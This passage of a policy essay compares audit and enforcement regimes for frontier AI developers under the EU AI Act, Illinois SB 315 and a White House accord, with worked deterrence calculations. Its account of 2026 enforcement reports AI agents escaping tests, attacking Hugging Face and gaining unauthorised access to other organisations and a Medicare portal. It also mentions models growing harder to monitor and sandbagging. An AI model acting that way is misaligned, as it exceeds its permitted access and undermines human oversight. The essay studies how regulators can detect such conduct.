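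*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access or giving misleading answers, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing an evaluation it would fail. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

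Illinois took the other approach. The act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers must publish a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the act. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results. Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, a news digest written before the signing, lists a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation.

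An Illinois auditor mainly checks what the developer did, which is a hidden action in the audit game, while the AI Office can study the model itself and so learn something about its hidden type. This matters because a developer could follow its safety framework fully and still have a dangerous model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, share a template with the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither of the older laws requires an annual independent audit. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to audits. SB 813 proposed state-designated private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing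 state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the Illinois law was the first in the country to make audits compulsory, so neither bill had done so by July 2026.

The federal government has only a voluntary agreement, which President Trump and six companies signed in September, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* names Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

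Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator does not have to announce visits and may see how a company treats its models between formal tests. But no law requires either company to keep its pledge.

| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | At the AI Office's discretion | Certain, once a year from 2028 | Promised, with no fixed frequency |
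| Notice | Request with reasons and a deadline | Known from the law | Agreed with the auditor |
| Depth of access | Up to that of employees, including weights | Enough to check compliance, on terms set by the act | Assessment of controls and monitoring |
| Who picks the auditor | The Commission | The developer, which also pays | The company |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible removal from the market | Reportedly up to $3 million per violation | None |
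| Must the inspector act? | No, either in evaluating or in fining | The audit must happen, but a penalty needs a case by the attorney general | No |

### A certain audit and a discretionary one

Illinois gains the advantage of commitment by fixing the audit rate in law. The AI Office has no such commitment, and one of its two grounds for an evaluation weakens its position further. If it may check compliance only when a developer's answers are insufficient, a developer with something to hide should give answers that look complete. The other ground, systemic risk, partly reduces this problem because it does not depend on the quality of the answers.

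The office may also lack the staff for frequent evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the number of leading developers is small, so even a few evaluations a year could give each one a substantial chance of being evaluated.

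How much this matters depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion can save $200 million, or 1% of turnover, by skipping a safeguard that the law requires. If the regulator catches the violation, the developer must pay for the safeguard and a fine of $600 million, or 3% of turnover. Under the formula used for the plants, the probability of an audit times the probability that the audit finds the violation must be at least 200/800 = 0.25 to deter the developer. The table shows how this threshold changes with the consequences of being caught.

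| Consequence when an audit finds the violation (hypothetical) | Audit probability × detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| Safeguard plus a fine of 3% of turnover | 0.25 |
| The same, but the regulator acts on half of its findings | 0.50 |
| The same, but the regulator acts on 30% of its findings | 0.83 |
| Safeguard plus a single penalty of $3 million | 0.985 |
| Safeguard plus lost sales worth 10% of turnover | 0.09 |

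With a fine of 3% of turnover, as in the EU, an annual audit would deter this developer even if it found only one violation in four. With a single penalty of $3 million, as in Illinois, the audit would have to find practically every violation. However, the audit is certain only in Illinois. If Illinois counted a hundred violations instead of one, the audit would need to find only 40% of them to deter the developer. A developer could also lose customers because of published audit results, and if the lost profits equaled 3% of turnover, finding one violation in four would again be enough.

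The EU's threshold is more demanding than it first appears, because the 3% fine is a maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what commitments the developer had made, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine. The third row of the table is close to the record of Gujarat's regulator after extreme pollution readings. If the Commission were as reluctant to penalize violations, it would have to evaluate nearly every developer with tests that missed almost nothing.

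A developer caught after a long violation may also end up better off than if it had complied, unless the Commission imposes several fines or the developer's turnover has grown. Skipping the safeguard for five years would save 5% of a year's turnover, if turnover stayed the same, while a single maximum fine would take back only 3%. The Commission need not run out of time to impose a fine, because it has five years after a continuing violation ends, and its requests for information restart that period.

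Removal from the market may be a stronger threat than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. If an order cost the developer in the example 10% of its turnover, a threshold of 0.09 would be enough. But a regulator may hesitate to issue such an order if customers depend on the model.

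Advance notice also reduces what an audit can find. A developer cannot easily retrain a model in the time it has to answer a request, but it can tighten its monitoring or security while the evaluators are there, as factories can run their filters for a scheduled visit. Records from the previous year are harder to stage, so an annual audit with a known date can still work if the auditor examines the whole year.

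### Requests for information, but no fines

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, these powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

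The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of their tests. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

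Whether the office is investigating the companies yet depends on whether requests for information count as an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office was investigating them. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that the Commission could still open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that several American states were investigating too.

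On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). All the companies had answered the August questions, and the office was still analysing the answers.

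Coverage up to early December includes no mention of an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine. Four months is a short time, and the office must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it. It is therefore too early to tell whether the Commission will use its stronger powers. So far, developers can learn only that the office asks questions soon after an incident becomes public.

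Illinois has no audit results yet because its audits begin in 2028. So far, outside evaluators have examined frontier models mostly because developers chose to give them access, as when Britain's AI Security Institute tested a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The incidents also exposed a dispute about whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the office will not apply the rules to the testing phase, but will apply them once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, developers are liable for an escape but not for careless testing that does no harm. Illinois law goes further here by requiring developers to cover the risks of using their models internally and report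 on them regularly.

### What a developer knows before its regulator

In August 2026, OpenAI learned of unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government in September. The delay shows that a developer can choose, at least for a while, when a government hears of an incident. OpenAI may not have meant to hide anything, since a company may need time to establish what happened.

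A reporting deadline limits that choice. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a developer that reports nothing is in effect declaring that nothing happened, and as with any other declaration in the audit game, someone must be able to find out if it is false. European law already requires developers to report serious incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Yet Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

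She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline cannot help in those cases, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. A strict duty to report may even discourage it from looking, so regulators would need to require monitoring as well as reports.

Inspectors can also learn from employees. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, and the Illinois act protects employees who report violations. A credible tip raises the inspector's estimate of the probability that a particular developer is violating the rules, which makes auditing that developer worthwhile even for an inspector who cannot commit to an audit policy in advance. The Commission's ordinary complaints tool is less useful because it requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes the obligations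 on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel for complaints about those obligations.

### Should audits be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory audits is that regulators otherwise depend on what developers say about themselves. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. In Europe, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar argument in an open letter in November. According to Uuk's summary, they demanded that the EU learn to verify developers' claims about matters such as test results, and follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

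Under the Illinois act, the developer hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before a reform made auditors there more accurate. Critics can object that an audit verifies little if the auditor wants to please the developer. Illinois could address this objection by adopting a similar reform while keeping audits mandatory. The AI Office is already closer to the reformed arrangement because the Commission chooses its own experts.

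Others doubt that auditors have good enough methods. In the sandbagging game, experienced researchers accused innocent models more often than guilty ones, and the White House Accord leaves companies to agree on standards later. This weakness is a serious problem for audits of whether a model is misaligned. It matters less for checks on whether a developer ran the tests it promised, secured its weights or reported an incident, which are closer to ordinary auditing. A law that begins with such checks can work before alignment testing matures, as long as nobody takes a clean report as proof that a model is safe.

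Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and the incidents that Virkkunen listed in October included some at independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico. More mandatory testing could mean more escapes unless evaluators improve their containment. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models. Access to weights carries a related risk, because a developer that has switched off its logs may be unable to tell whether a leak came from an evaluator. The regulation limits this measure to what an evaluation needs and requires experts to follow security protocols, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

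Companies' most immediate objection is the cost of meeting different rules in different places. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The three American laws share a template, which reduces the problem, and the Illinois act includes provisions for compatibility with some other regimes. That act passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. A single federal law would simplify the rules more, but the accord creates no legal duty.

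Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they start sooner and leave companies free to change their methods as the technology changes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms more critically, as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. In theory, if signing is easy, safe and careless companies will both sign, a pooling outcome in which signatures don't help the inspector tell them apart. The inspector could learn more from what a company lets its auditor see and publish, because openness is more likely to hurt a company with something to hide. According to the accord itself, it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

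A cooperative regulator might also learn more than a threatening one. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, that the AI Office intends to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Dialogue suits developers that do not know their own systems well, since they gain from sharing what they find. It is less useful with a developer that knows its systems well but would rather not disclose what it knows. The office found the voluntary documents insufficient, which suggests that dialogue works better when the office can also inspect.
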